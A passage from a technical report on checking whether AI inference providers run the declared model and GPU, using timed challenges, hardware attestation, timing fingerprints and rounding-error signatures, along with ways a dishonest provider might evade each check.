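Monfared and colleagues designed timed challenges for the hardest case, in which the verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU. They tested four kinds of task on two data-centre cards, the H100 and the smaller, older T4.

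| Test | What the GPU has to do | What it mainly uses | Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Search for an input whose hash falls below a target | Memory and general-purpose cores | T4 |
| Sequential | Square large numbers over and over | General-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply two matrices of 32,768 by 32,768 numbers | Tensor cores, which do most of a language model's arithmetic | H100 |
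| Memory residency | Compute a hash from 60 GB of data stored on the card | Memory | H100 |

The hashing test resembles Bitcoin mining. The GPU tries inputs until one works, and the verifier can check the winning input with a single hash. Each attempt needs a megabyte of memory, which makes the search inefficient on other kinds of chip. The search slowed when a small language model ran on the same T4, and slowed more with a larger one. But the time also depends heavily on luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so even the average over the experiment's 300 solutions is uncertain by about 6%.

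The sequential test is much more predictable. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors can't speed up a chain, though a GPU can work on many chains at once. With 256 chains on the T4, the times varied little and rose almost in proportion to the number of steps. They also changed when language models ran on the same card, because both competed for the general-purpose cores.

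For the matrix test, the verifier sends a random value from which the GPU generates two matrices to multiply. She checks the product with Freivalds' test, using five random vectors, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/32. The multiplication takes 7.0 × 10¹³ operations. At peak rates, this needs at least 71 ms on an H100 SXM and 226 ms on an A100 SXM, a difference large enough to measure over most networks.

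That comparison is calculated because the experiments did not include an A100. The experiments also repeated the multiplication until the result met a target, so the time again depends on chance. A verifier who wants to identify the GPU class should probably ask for a fixed number of multiplications. The product matrix takes up 2.1 GB in 16-bit numbers, so she should stop the clock when its hash arrives and collect the matrix afterwards.

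None of the four tests was run on two GPU classes to see whether it could tell them apart, so they are better evidence that a verifier can detect a busy GPU than that she can detect one of the wrong class.

### Checking that data stays on the card

The memory-residency test is the most practical of the four because it runs only occasionally. The verifier first fills most of the card's memory with random data, which the provider can't compress. At random moments she sends fresh random numbers. The GPU has to combine them with the stored data in a long hash computation, in which each result determines where to read next. If the data is still on the card, the answer comes quickly. If the provider has moved it to the server's main memory, it has to come back over PCIe, and the extra delay is approximately

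size of the data ÷ bandwidth of the link.

NVIDIA's figure of 128 GB/s for this link counts both directions. A fetch uses one direction, at up to 64 GB/s, so fetching 60 GB takes about 940 ms. In 550 tests on an H100, Monfared and colleagues found that challenges took more than 350 ms longer when the data was in main memory than when it was on the card. The link can carry only about 22 GB in 350 ms, so each challenge may have read only part of the data. The researchers could still distinguish the two cases when the challenge came from a remote machine.

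The formula also shows how sensitive the test can be. If a provider moved 16 GB of the data off the card to make room for the weights of an undeclared 8-billion-parameter model, the answer would take about 250 ms longer, provided the challenge reads all of the data. In the experiments, Qwen2.5-72B forced part of the data off the card, causing a visible delay.

The waiting time before each challenge was random, with every value up to 120 seconds equally likely. A provider that removes the data for more than 120 seconds will therefore always face a challenge before restoring it. If it removes the data for only ten seconds, the probability of a challenge is about 16%.

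The test hardly affects the card's speed or power use, whereas the other three run continuously and slow the language model noticeably. However, this test uses a lot of memory. On an 80 GB H100, 60 GB of test data leaves room for the customer's model and about 30,000 tokens of context, but not for a 70-billion-parameter model. An honest provider would have to buy more cards to serve the same customers.

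Monfared and colleagues also propose mixing a rounding signature into the stored data, so that a different GPU class would produce a wrong or late answer. They describe all their measurements as indicators, not as cryptographic proof that a computation was correct. They leave formal thresholds for each type of hardware to future work, so they report no false-alarm or miss rates. Without those rates, a verifier can't calculate how much a passed test should change her odds.

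### From the challenge to the customer's query

A correct answer on time shows that the provider had suitable hardware available at that moment, but not that the same hardware served the customer. A provider could run its service on A100s and keep a few H100s for inspections. Monfared and colleagues accept that a provider may forward a challenge to another card of the same model. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the test can't tie an answer to a particular server. Even a test that identified individual cards by their internal delays would show only which card had answered the challenge.

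The tests that use the card's full capacity, by multiplying large matrices at top speed, also leave it little capacity to serve customers, so they measure what it can do when it isn't serving them.

An inspector can partly check a provider's declared hardware by challenging every card at once. Suppose the provider declares 100 H100s, and the inspector sends 100 separate tasks of ten large multiplications each. The provider needs at least 0.71 seconds with all 100 cards, and at least 1.42 seconds with only 50. Answers that arrive on time are good evidence of the provider's total capacity at that moment, but not of how it used that capacity an hour earlier.

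She could also use an ordinary query as the challenge. She would send a prompt that the provider can't predict, require the root of the trace along with the answer, and then open and recompute a sample of the records, as described in the previous section. This way, she would be timing the same work that the trace describes. She would still have only an upper limit on how long that work took, and several kinds of hardware might meet it. Her result would also apply only to her own queries, unless the provider can't distinguish them from other customers' queries.

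### What NVIDIA's attestation establishes

Attestation could connect the hardware to the query more directly. NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode since the H100's generation, which works together with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Gu and colleagues traced how the GPU proves its identity in this mode:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
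2. A program in the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates, which links the key that signs the GPU's reports to NVIDIA's root certificate. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 records, which contain hashes of components such as its firmware and configuration.
4. The program compares these hashes with reference values from NVIDIA for the installed driver and firmware. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

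If everything matches, the verifier can conclude that the device is a genuine NVIDIA GPU running approved firmware. One of the five certificates is a "model certificate", so attestation probably also supports the class claim, although Gu and colleagues don't say whether it distinguishes between versions of the H100. The attestation report doesn't cover the weights, the query or the running time.

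The checking program also runs on the provider's premises, so a distant customer needs evidence that nobody has altered it. The main processor can supply this evidence in its own signed statement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party checks the statements from the processor and the GPU together. The processor's statement covers the software loaded when the virtual machine started, so the customer needs a further record to learn what that software did later.

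### Binding attestation to a model and a run

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adds such a record. The customer sends her query with a fresh random challenge. Software in the confidential virtual machine hashes the weights, the tokenizer (which divides text into tokens), the query and the response. It combines these hashes with the challenge and the GPU's report, and the processor signs the result together with a measurement of the virtual machine's software.

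The customer can then check that the signature comes from a genuine processor, that the challenge is hers, and that the software and the GPU match their reference values. She compares the hash of the weights with one from an authority she trusts, so the provider never has to show her the weights. An encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU ensures that the attested GPU stays in use throughout the run.

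This covers the weights claim, the class claim and, if the software is correct, the computation claim. Chantasantitam and colleagues built it on an H100 NVL and report that common operations took less than 11% longer. In their tests on datasets, producing the signed statements took about a second. The customer's whole answer might take only 1.4 seconds, so it would make sense to attest a long conversation once rather than each reply, which the design allows.

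The signed record contains no times, but a provider could add them. The attested software could time each pass with the virtual machine's protected clock and include the root of the trace among the hashes. Premises 1 and 2 would then depend on software that the verifier has checked instead of on the provider's word. This suggestion follows from the design, but Chantasantitam and colleagues did not test it.

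The verifier would also need a separate profile for confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a clear slowdown for two language models and advises against assuming one fixed overhead for all models. A verifier using a profile from ordinary runs might therefore reject an honest provider. The H100 server that Gu and colleagues studied supported only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, too few for a large model that spans several GPUs. On the newer Blackwell systems, confidential mode also encrypts the links between GPUs.

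All of this depends on the chips keeping their keys secret, and Monfared and colleagues cite practical attacks that have broken the protections in Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware. The threat model in *PAL\*M* excludes physical attacks, including swapping the GPU. That exclusion may be acceptable to a customer of a commercial service, but a state that owns the data centre can physically attack a chip in a laboratory.

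If the attestation is sound, the verifier knows the GPU class without timing anything. Timing is most useful as a separate check in case the attestation has failed. A provider with a stolen key could falsely attest that its A100 is an H100, but the A100 would still need at least 226 ms for the large multiplication. A timed challenge would expose the false attestation, unless the provider could send the challenge to a real H100.

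## Which models and devices fit the same timings

Suppose the protected clock works and the customer can be sure that each pass through her 8-billion-parameter model took 5.5 milliseconds (ms). An H100 SXM needs at least 4.8 ms to read the model's 16 GB of weights, so 5.5 ms fits the provider's claim. Premise 4 requires that no other combination of model and device available to the provider would also fit that time, but several would.

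### A fast card can wait

A card's owner can delay a fast card's output until the expected time has passed, but can't make a slow card run faster than its hardware allows. For example, an A100 SXM takes at least 7.8 ms to read 16 GB.

A time of 5.5 ms is therefore evidence that the hardware was at least this capable, but not that it was an H100 SXM. If the card read all 16 GB in that time, its memory bandwidth was at least 2.9 TB/s. This rules out a single A100 SXM but not an H100 NVL, which could have finished in 4.1 ms, or any newer card with more bandwidth. To set a lower limit on the card's arithmetic rate, the verifier would have to time a long prompt.

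Memory capacity has the same asymmetry, because a provider can fill spare memory with anything. The 60 GB of test data that Monfared and colleagues stored on an H100 would fit on an 80 GB A100 but not on a 40 GB one.

Someone who rents an H100 and fears getting an older card mostly needs a lower limit on the card's capability. An inspector is more likely to worry about hidden capacity. Suppose a provider declares an H100 but uses a newer card with a bandwidth of 8 TB/s (an invented figure). This card reads the weights in 2 ms, which leaves 3.5 ms of each 5.5 ms pass free, or 64% of its time. The inspector sees nothing wrong because every pass still takes 5.5 ms.

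### Less work on a slower card

The lower limit on bandwidth holds only if the card read all 16 GB. If the provider rounds the weights to 4 bits, they take only about 4 GB, and an A100 SXM can read them in about 2 ms. Even with inefficient software, it could finish each pass in under 5.5 ms and wait for the remaining time.

Run time depends on the model and the device together. To a first approximation,

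time = amount of work ÷ speed of the hardware,

so halving both leaves the time unchanged. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, measured how much each matters. They ran 16 small language models on an RTX 4090, a consumer card, and again on the main processor of the same computer. The average time between tokens ranged from about 3 to 10 ms on the GPU, depending on the model, and from 20 to 140 ms on the processor.

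One of their models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, took 7.0 ms per token on the RTX 4090. At 16 bits, its weights would take up 16 GB, and reading them in 7.0 ms would require a bandwidth of 2.3 TB/s. That is more than even an A100 has, so the weights almost certainly had fewer than 16 bits. A verifier who assumed 16-bit weights would have seen a time below the A100's floor and concluded that the hardware was better than an A100.

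Even the claim that the hardware is at least as capable as declared requires evidence that the provider did the declared work. A verifier can get that evidence by recomputing a sample of committed records, but only if the provider commits to them before the timed period ends. Otherwise, a provider using an A100 could compute the correct values afterwards.

Requiring correct values doesn't fully restore the minimum time per generated token, because of speculative decoding. An A100 that checks four guessed tokens per pass on average needs about 2 ms per token, plus the draft model's time, and all its 16-bit values are still correct. Prompt processing gives a firmer limit, since guessing ahead saves no arithmetic there. A prompt of 4,096 tokens takes about 6.6 × 10¹³ operations, which need at least 66 ms on an H100 SXM and 210 ms on an A100 SXM. If the provider commits to correct values for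 a new prompt of this length within 100 ms, it can't have computed them all on a single A100.

### Eight substitutions

The table assumes the provider claims to have run the 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format on one H100 SXM, one token at a time. It shows which measurements would reveal that something else ran. The careless provider reports its actual times and memory use. The deceptive provider can add any delay and misdescribe the work, but it can't change the clock. The entries follow from the floors and from how the substitutions work; nobody has tested them as a set.

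| What really ran | Careless: total time | Careless: operator times | Careless: memory use | Deceptive: total time | Deceptive: operator times | Deceptive: memory use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tune of the same shape, on an H100 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| An 8-bit or 4-bit copy, on an H100 | Usually | Usually | Yes | No | No | No |
| A 4-bit copy, on an A100 | Usually | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
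| A smaller model, on an H100 | Usually | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A stored answer | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The declared model, on a newer GPU | Usually | Usually | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| The declared model, on four A100s | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The declared model, on one A100 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further, which changes the values of its weights but not their number or arrangement. The GPU does the same work for both models, so more precise timing doesn't help tell them apart. Their timings may differ, however, when speed depends on the text. With speculative decoding, for example, a draft model that predicts the original model well may predict the fine-tune less well, which would make the fine-tune run more slowly. Such effects can be strong. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks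 on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used the delays between packets to tell with 94.7% accuracy whether a user had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random ones. These effects could help a verifier detect a fine-tune, but they also make honest answers to different prompts vary in speed, and her profile has to allow for that.

An 8-bit copy of a model is hard to recognise from its text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, but the classifiers' accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reported accuracies of about 98% for telling different models apart and 80% for telling larger and smaller models of the same family apart. Timing could reveal the copy when the provider is careless, since an 8-bit copy will often finish in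 less than the minimum time for the 16-bit model. If the provider adds a delay, neither the text nor the total time reveals the copy.

Operator times are somewhat harder to match than the total, since the substitute has to be fast enough at every step. Rounding the weights to 4 bits doesn't shrink the key-value cache. With 100,000 tokens of context, the cache takes up 13.1 GB, which takes at least 6.4 ms to read on an A100 but only 3.9 ms on an H100. The minimum total time is about 8.4 ms for the 4-bit copy on the A100 and 8.7 ms for the declared model on the H100, so the substitute could match the total. Its operators that read the cache would still be too slow, unless the provider also stored the cache in fewer bits.

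Customers have most reason to fear a provider running a smaller model with an added delay, because this substitution saves the provider the most money while looking normal. A customer who expects a token every 5.5 ms has no reason to be suspicious when tokens arrive at that rate. Checking the output text is more useful for detecting this substitution than measuring token timings.

A stored answer takes almost no time to send, so a careless provider's cache is easy to spot. A prompt that nobody has sent before makes stored answers useless, even to a deceptive provider. But honest providers also store intermediate results so that they can skip part of the processing for prompts that begin with the same text. The verifier should ask them to declare this reuse, or she will mistake it for cheating.

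Four A100s together have more bandwidth and arithmetic capacity than one H100. Two could match its speed in generation but not in prompt processing. A careless provider's trace would show the cards exchanging results, and each card would hold only a quarter of the weights. A provider would probably use four A100s instead of one H100 only if it already owned them or couldn't get H100s.

The timing check detects a deceptive provider in only one row of the table, where the provider does all the work it promised by running the full declared model on a single A100.

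### How much a fit should change the verifier's mind

Suppose an honest run fits the profile 95% of the time, and a 4-bit copy with a well-chosen delay fits 90% of the time. (These figures are invented, and so are the others in this example, except where a source is named.) A fit then multiplies the odds of an honest run by

0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06.

A customer who was 70% sure of the provider beforehand should now be 71% sure. Starting at 70% isn't unreasonable for an unfamiliar reseller, since recent audits found that a substantial fraction of commercial endpoints deviate from the vendor's reference weights, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026).

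A miss would change her confidence more than a pass would. Honest runs miss 5% of the time and the delayed copy misses 10% of the time, so a miss would halve the odds that the run was honest and lower her confidence to 54%.

Ten fits in a row would raise it to 80% if they were independent. But a provider that has found the right delay will probably use that delay every time, in which case the later fits add almost no evidence.

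In practice, the customer has several rival explanations in mind, and a fit affects them differently.

| Rival explanation | Share of her doubt before the fit | Chance that it fits | Share of her doubt after the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-bit copy left in service by mistake | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| A fine-tune of the same shape | 20% | 95% | 39% |
| A 4-bit copy with added delay | 30% | 90% | 56% |

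Together, these alternatives fit 48.5% of the time. A fit therefore multiplies the odds by 1.96 and raises her confidence from 70% to 82%. Nearly all of the gain comes from ruling out the mistake. If she had suspected deception from the start, the same measurement would have raised her confidence much less.

She could learn more from a test with different weaknesses. *One Token Is Enough* compares how often a model gives each possible one-token answer to a set of short prompts. Across 165 models on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, its full test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors (its equal error rate). Passing such a test multiplies the odds that a model is genuine, rather than an impostor of that kind, by about 13. A lightly rounded copy of the right model would probably be harder to detect.

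### Recognising models from response timing

Several teams have tried to identify a model from the timing of its responses. They did well enough that their results seem to contradict the table.

Alhazbi and colleagues recorded the network traffic of ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and trained a classifier to identify the model from the sizes of the packets and the time between them. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 85% for traffic from a different day, 74% for traffic from a different network and 71% for traffic through a VPN.

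Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected 60,000 exchanges with ten open models of roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but it relied much more on packet sizes than on timing. In a smaller comparison of different kinds of evidence, its accuracy was 95.7% with all of them and 66.5% with timing alone.

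The packet timing came largely from the software, so an update could change it. On a server with H100 NVL cards, Pouryousef and colleagues measured median gaps between packets of 19 to 52 ms, depending on the model. One of these cards can read a 15-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format in under 8 ms, so most of each gap must have come from something other than the memory limit.

Their classifier also distinguished Qwen3-14B from a fine-tune of it, correctly identifying 100% of the original's responses and 96.7% of the fine-tune's. This is consistent with the table. Pouryousef and colleagues attribute the difference to what the two models write, since different text produces packets of different sizes at different times. If a verifier made both models repeat the same text, most of the difference should disappear.

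Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tried to measure a model's size without a list of candidates. They sent long prompts of various lengths and asked for very short answers, so that prompt processing took up nearly all of the time. They then fitted the formula

time ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α,

where L is the number of layers, ℓ is the length of the prompt, and d is the hidden dimension, meaning the length of the vector that passes from layer to layer. The constants α and β come from timing known models. Given d, the formula can be solved for L, and L and d together give an estimate of the number of parameters.

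For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of both depth and size were off by about 50% on average, even when d was known. The error was only about 15% for Qwen2.5-7B, but it often exceeded 100% for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. With an error of 50%, a verifier could mistake an 8-billion-parameter model for one with 4 or 12 billion. More queries hardly improved the estimates for the larger models, which suggests that the error comes from the formula rather than from noise.

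The constant β combines the hardware's speed, the number format and the software's efficiency. If a verifier calibrated β on an H100 and the provider used an A100, which is 3.2 times slower at peak rates, a 32-layer model would appear to have about 100 layers. She can solve for the model if she knows the device, or for the device if she knows the model, but when she has only a provider's claim, she is usually unsure of both. Even within one test setup, the Qwen3.5 models needed a different β from the other models. Ellis and colleagues say that their estimates depend on a calibrated serving stack and that they haven't tested the estimates in varied serving environments.

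### Providers that shape their timing

None of the services measured in these experiments tried to disguise their timing. Alhazbi and colleagues explicitly assume that a reseller secretly forwarding prompts to an established provider won't randomise its response times, because that would make the service worse and users suspicious. This is plausible for a reseller that can only make the service slower than the original, but not for a provider that substitutes a cheaper, faster model, because a delay would only slow that model to the speed the customer expects.

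They also suggest recalibrating when the hardware changes. The service's operator could do that, but a verifier trying to find out whether the hardware has changed can't.

The classifiers can also choose only from a fixed list. Given a model that isn't on the list, or a listed model on an unfamiliar device, they still output one of the candidates. Pouryousef and colleagues found that accuracy fell only from 98.5% with five candidates to 92.2% with twenty, but a deceptive provider can choose from far more than twenty models, and from many combinations of model, number format and hardware.

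Small changes can also make the fingerprints less accurate, even when nobody is trying to evade detection. When Pouryousef and colleagues reworded the prompts, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, reduced it to between 75% and 88.8%. They suggest traffic shaping, such as delaying or grouping packets, as a possible defence against their classifier, but didn't test it.

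A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test queries and send them to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. Very long prompts that ask for almost no output, like those of Ellis and colleagues, would stand out. A verifier would do better to time ordinary queries, although these give less precise measurements.

Honest providers also have a reason to alter their timing, because the patterns that identify a model also reveal what its users are doing. Pouryousef and colleagues used encrypted traffic to identify which of six kinds of task a user had set, such as writing code or summarising a text, with an average accuracy of 76.7%. To an outside observer, a provider that adds random delays to protect its customers would look much the same as one that adds them to hide a smaller model.

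## Rounding errors as a second calibrated bound

A provider can make a fast card look slower by adding a delay, but the delay doesn't change the numbers the card computes. Those numbers contain rounding errors, which depend partly on the GPU and its software. The errors form a *rounding signature*, which a verifier can compare with a profile as she does with execution times.

### Three numbers in two orders

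In FP16, a 16-bit number format, the largest number is 65,504, and numbers near that size have to be multiples of 32. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, use the format to show why the order of a sum matters:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. That isn't a multiple of 32, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

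Matrix multiplication consists of sums like these. Each number that comes out of the customer's matrix is a sum of 4,096 products, and the chip fixes part of the order in which the GPU adds them, because its tensor cores add products in small groups. On an A100, each step adds eight products to a running total (Cankaya, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, 2026). Tensor cores also don't follow IEEE 754, the usual standard for rounding, so even a single instruction can give different results on different generations of GPU, according to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025). Badash and colleagues give a sum of four products that comes to 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S.

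Software determines the rest of the order. A kernel divides the matrix into tiles and may split a long sum among several groups of threads. The library chooses the kernel based on the tensor shapes, which change with the batch size. So the last digits of the customer's results can change when someone else's query joins the batch.

Such differences rarely matter, but they can change the text when two words are about equally likely, and once one word differs, everything after it may differ too. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked one model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38% on an A100, and 50% or 56% on an H100, depending on the software.

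### A tolerance for each operator

The timing profile has a calculated floor and a calibrated band for each operator. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) does much the same for rounding errors, with a calculated worst case and a calibrated threshold.

For the worst case, let u be the largest relative error that one operation can make. In FP32, a 32-bit format, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a computer adds n numbers one after another, the error in the sum is at most

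γ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u ÷ (1 − (n − 1)u).

For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, assuming that every rounding error pushes the sum in the same direction. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, so γ falls to about 4u√(n − 1), or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the bound holds with probability at least 99.93%. TAO computes such bounds for each operator separately. It doesn't carry them from one operator to the next, which Yao and colleagues consider impractical in a deep network.

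To calibrate the thresholds, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and on four types of GPU: the A100, the H100, the RTX 4090 and the RTX 6000. For every operator, they compared the outputs of each pair of cards number by number and recorded the percentiles of the differences. At each percentile, they took the largest value across all pairs and inputs and tripled it as a safety margin. Each operator therefore has a limit at each percentile. For example, at least half of its output numbers must differ by no more than one amount, and at least 99% by no more than a larger amount, so a cheat can't use the largest permitted error on every number.

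The calibrated thresholds were much tighter than the worst-case bounds for two language models, Qwen3-8B and the older BERT-large. For both, the calibrated errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds. On Qwen3-8B, the differences between cards were mostly 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, while the bounds were mostly 10⁻³ to 10⁻². For ResNet-152, an image network, the calibrated errors were usually close to the bounds. The differences between cards also didn't build up from the first operator to the last, so the thresholds can stay tight throughout the model.

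### Finding the first wrong operator

TAO uses these limits to settle disputes about an answer:

1. The model's owner commits to the weights, the list of operators and the thresholds.
2. The provider answers a query and commits to the input, the output, and a description of its device and software.
3. For a limited time, anyone may rerun the query. If nobody objects, the answer stands.
4. If a challenger's result differs by more than the thresholds allow, the provider has to divide the model into consecutive slices and commit to what went into and came out of each.
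5. The challenger reruns the slices and picks the first one whose output is outside the thresholds. The provider divides that slice again, and they repeat this until a single operator remains.

By then both sides agree on the operator's inputs, since the challenger accepted everything before it, and they disagree only about its output. Checking that output takes little compute. If it exceeds the worst-case bound, the provider loses the dispute. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the output meets the calibrated thresholds. This works as long as most of the committee is honest.

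The models in the tests had between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. With two slices per round, the search took 11 to 13 rounds to find the disputed operator. With 12 or more slices, it took about three rounds on BERT-large. During the search, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the arithmetic of one full pass. That is far less than a cryptographic proof would need, but the challenger also has to rerun the query before the dispute starts, which requires the model's weights and hardware comparable to the provider's.

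The provider's deposit has to cover a fine large enough to deter cheating. The fine has to exceed what the provider saves by cheating, divided by the difference between the probability of fining a provider that cheats and the probability of fining an honest one. The calculation is similar to the one for covert providers, except that TAO also accounts for wrongful fines.

When two words score almost equally, honest runs may pick different ones, so these near-ties need a separate rule. Yao and colleagues suggest that the provider commit in advance to a way of breaking them.

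### Attacks within the tolerance

A provider that knows every operator's limit might change the answer by altering many intermediate results slightly, while keeping each operator within its limit. Yao and colleagues tested such attacks on three models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against each kind of limit, taking the worst result for each model.

| Limit on each operator | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
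|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated bound, assuming random errors | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Calculated bound, no such assumption | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

None of the 1,250 attempts on each model got past the calibrated thresholds, even when the thresholds were loosened by a factor of three. With that many attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. Honest runs on 1,000 inputs raised no disputes.

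The often-quoted 2.4% figure depends on the assumption that rounding errors are random. Without that assumption, the calculated bound is much too loose to stop a careful attacker on either language model. TAO therefore relies heavily on the committee, which applies the tighter thresholds.

TAO adds little overhead in normal operation. On Qwen3-8B, the software settings it needs added 0.3% to the running time. But these experiments used FP32, and most providers serve language models in 16 bits or fewer. In FP32, the customer's 8-billion-parameter model would take 32 GB, and an H100 SXM would need at least 9.6 milliseconds per token instead of 4.8.

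TAO could instead be calibrated for BF16, but the results might be worse. A single rounding error in BF16 can be 65,536 times as large as one in FP32, so the thresholds would probably be much wider. The calculated bounds also assume IEEE 754 arithmetic, so they would need reworking for tensor cores. The 0% success rate is good evidence only for FP32.

Passing TAO's check supports the weights claim and the computation claim, but not the class claim. The thresholds are three times the largest difference between any two of the four GPU types, so an honest result from an RTX 4090 should pass even if the provider says it came from an H100. Yao and colleagues intended this so that users could run models on whatever hardware was available.

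Two related methods have the same limitation. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider sends a record of the model's intermediate results that is over 1,000 times smaller than the results themselves. *TOPLOC* reports detecting every unauthorised change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers belonging to many people, used TOPLOC to check the computers' work up to 100 times faster than they produced it. The check can be this fast because the verifier has the whole text and can process it like a prompt, while the provider had to generate it one token at a time.

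In *DiFR* (2025), the verifier also reruns the model and tests statistically whether the differences between the two runs are harmless numerical noise. These methods have to ignore such noise, including differences between GPUs, so they can't use those differences to identify the GPU.

### Identical bits from ordinary software

Yao and colleagues say that nondeterminism is "intrinsic to production GPU stacks", and that even repeated runs on the same GPU can differ. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees. He ran many models on rented GPUs using vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two popular serving programs, without changing them or turning on any deterministic settings. With rare exceptions, repeated runs gave identical bits when he fixed

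- the GPU product,
- the model's weights and their number format,
- the software versions and kernels,
- the way the model was divided among GPUs, and
- the batch size.

Separate cards of the same product also gave matching results. This makes a rounding profile much easier to calibrate than a timing profile. H100s may run at slightly different speeds, but they should all produce the same bits, so the verifier may need only one card for calibration.

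The signature seems to identify a chip design rather than a product. Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven GPUs. The A100 SXM and A100 PCIe gave results identical to each other, as did the H100 PCIe, H100 NVL and H200. The A40 differed from the A100, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. He didn't include the H100 SXM in this comparison, but it probably has the same signature as the other H100s because it uses the same chip.

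The exceptions come from kernels that use *atomic additions*, in which many threads add their results to the same place in memory in whatever order they finish. That order depends on factors such as heat and memory traffic, so nobody can reproduce it. Cankaya found this only in certain kernels for models with integer weights. Qwen3-8B with one type of 4-bit weights gave repeatable results with one kernel but not with another. A verifier who relies on exact bits would have to forbid such kernels, or a provider could use them to explain away any mismatch. Cankaya's results cover only inference, the running of a finished model, and training uses atomic additions more often.

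TAO and Cankaya disagree mostly about what the verifier can hold fixed. Honest results differ across GPUs and software, and TAO is right to allow for that. For inference on a known GPU with known software, the evidence favours Cankaya. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) report similar results from their company's own service. On H100s, 10,000 runs matched exactly, even across different machines, but no A100 run matched an H100 run. Unlike Cankaya, they wrote special kernels to guarantee exact matches on the same type of GPU, and these ran at 95% to 98% of normal speed. Their service settles disputes by rerunning the query on the same type of GPU and comparing the bytes.

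Alves and colleagues also found that faulty memory caused some mismatches during testing until they turned on error correction. So a single mismatch doesn't prove that a provider cheated.

Exact comparison has a practical advantage over tolerances because it works with hashes. Two nearly equal results have completely different hashes, so TAO has to compare the numbers themselves. When results must match bit for bit, the provider can commit to the hash of one tensor near the end of the model, because an error anywhere before it will almost certainly change the hash.

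The provider also has to record the batch size, one whole number, at every pass. In Cankaya's tests, the number of other queries in the batch usually affected the results, but not for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The content of those queries never affected the results, so it can stay private.

Software updates can change the signature, as they can change a timing profile. On A100s, versions 12.8 and 12.9 of NVIDIA's CUDA software gave identical bits. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1, intermediate results differed by 1% to 5%.

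A verifier that uses a different GPU model loses most of these advantages. Cankaya replayed A100 runs on H100s and compared the effects of various changes with the ordinary difference between the two cards. Switching between two 4-bit formats had an effect 27 times as large as that difference during prompt processing, and changing the attention software had an effect about 10 times as large. The effects of changing the batch size, or the number of GPUs that shared the model, could not be distinguished from noise. To check details like these, the verifier needs the same chip or a way to imitate it.

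### Imitating a GPU on an ordinary processor

Badash and colleagues fed tensor cores carefully chosen numbers to work out how they round. Their software then reproduces the tensor cores' matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. It succeeded in every test, including multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, and covers NVIDIA's Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace GPU generations.

Cankaya's emulator covers the rest of a language model too. It copies how tensor cores group and truncate their sums, and the order in which each kernel combines its tiles. GPUs also use built-in tables to approximate functions such as exponentials, so he recorded the GPU's result for every possible 32-bit input, which takes 4 GB for one function.

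He tested it on Qwen3-4B against four GPUs, the A100, H100, L40 and L40S. Every bit matched at every length tested when the kernels came from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open library, including all 71 million intermediate numbers in one attention block with 4,000 tokens. He also reproduced a complete pass through all 36 layers on an A100, once with 32 tokens and once with 250. Most of the other tests covered single blocks.

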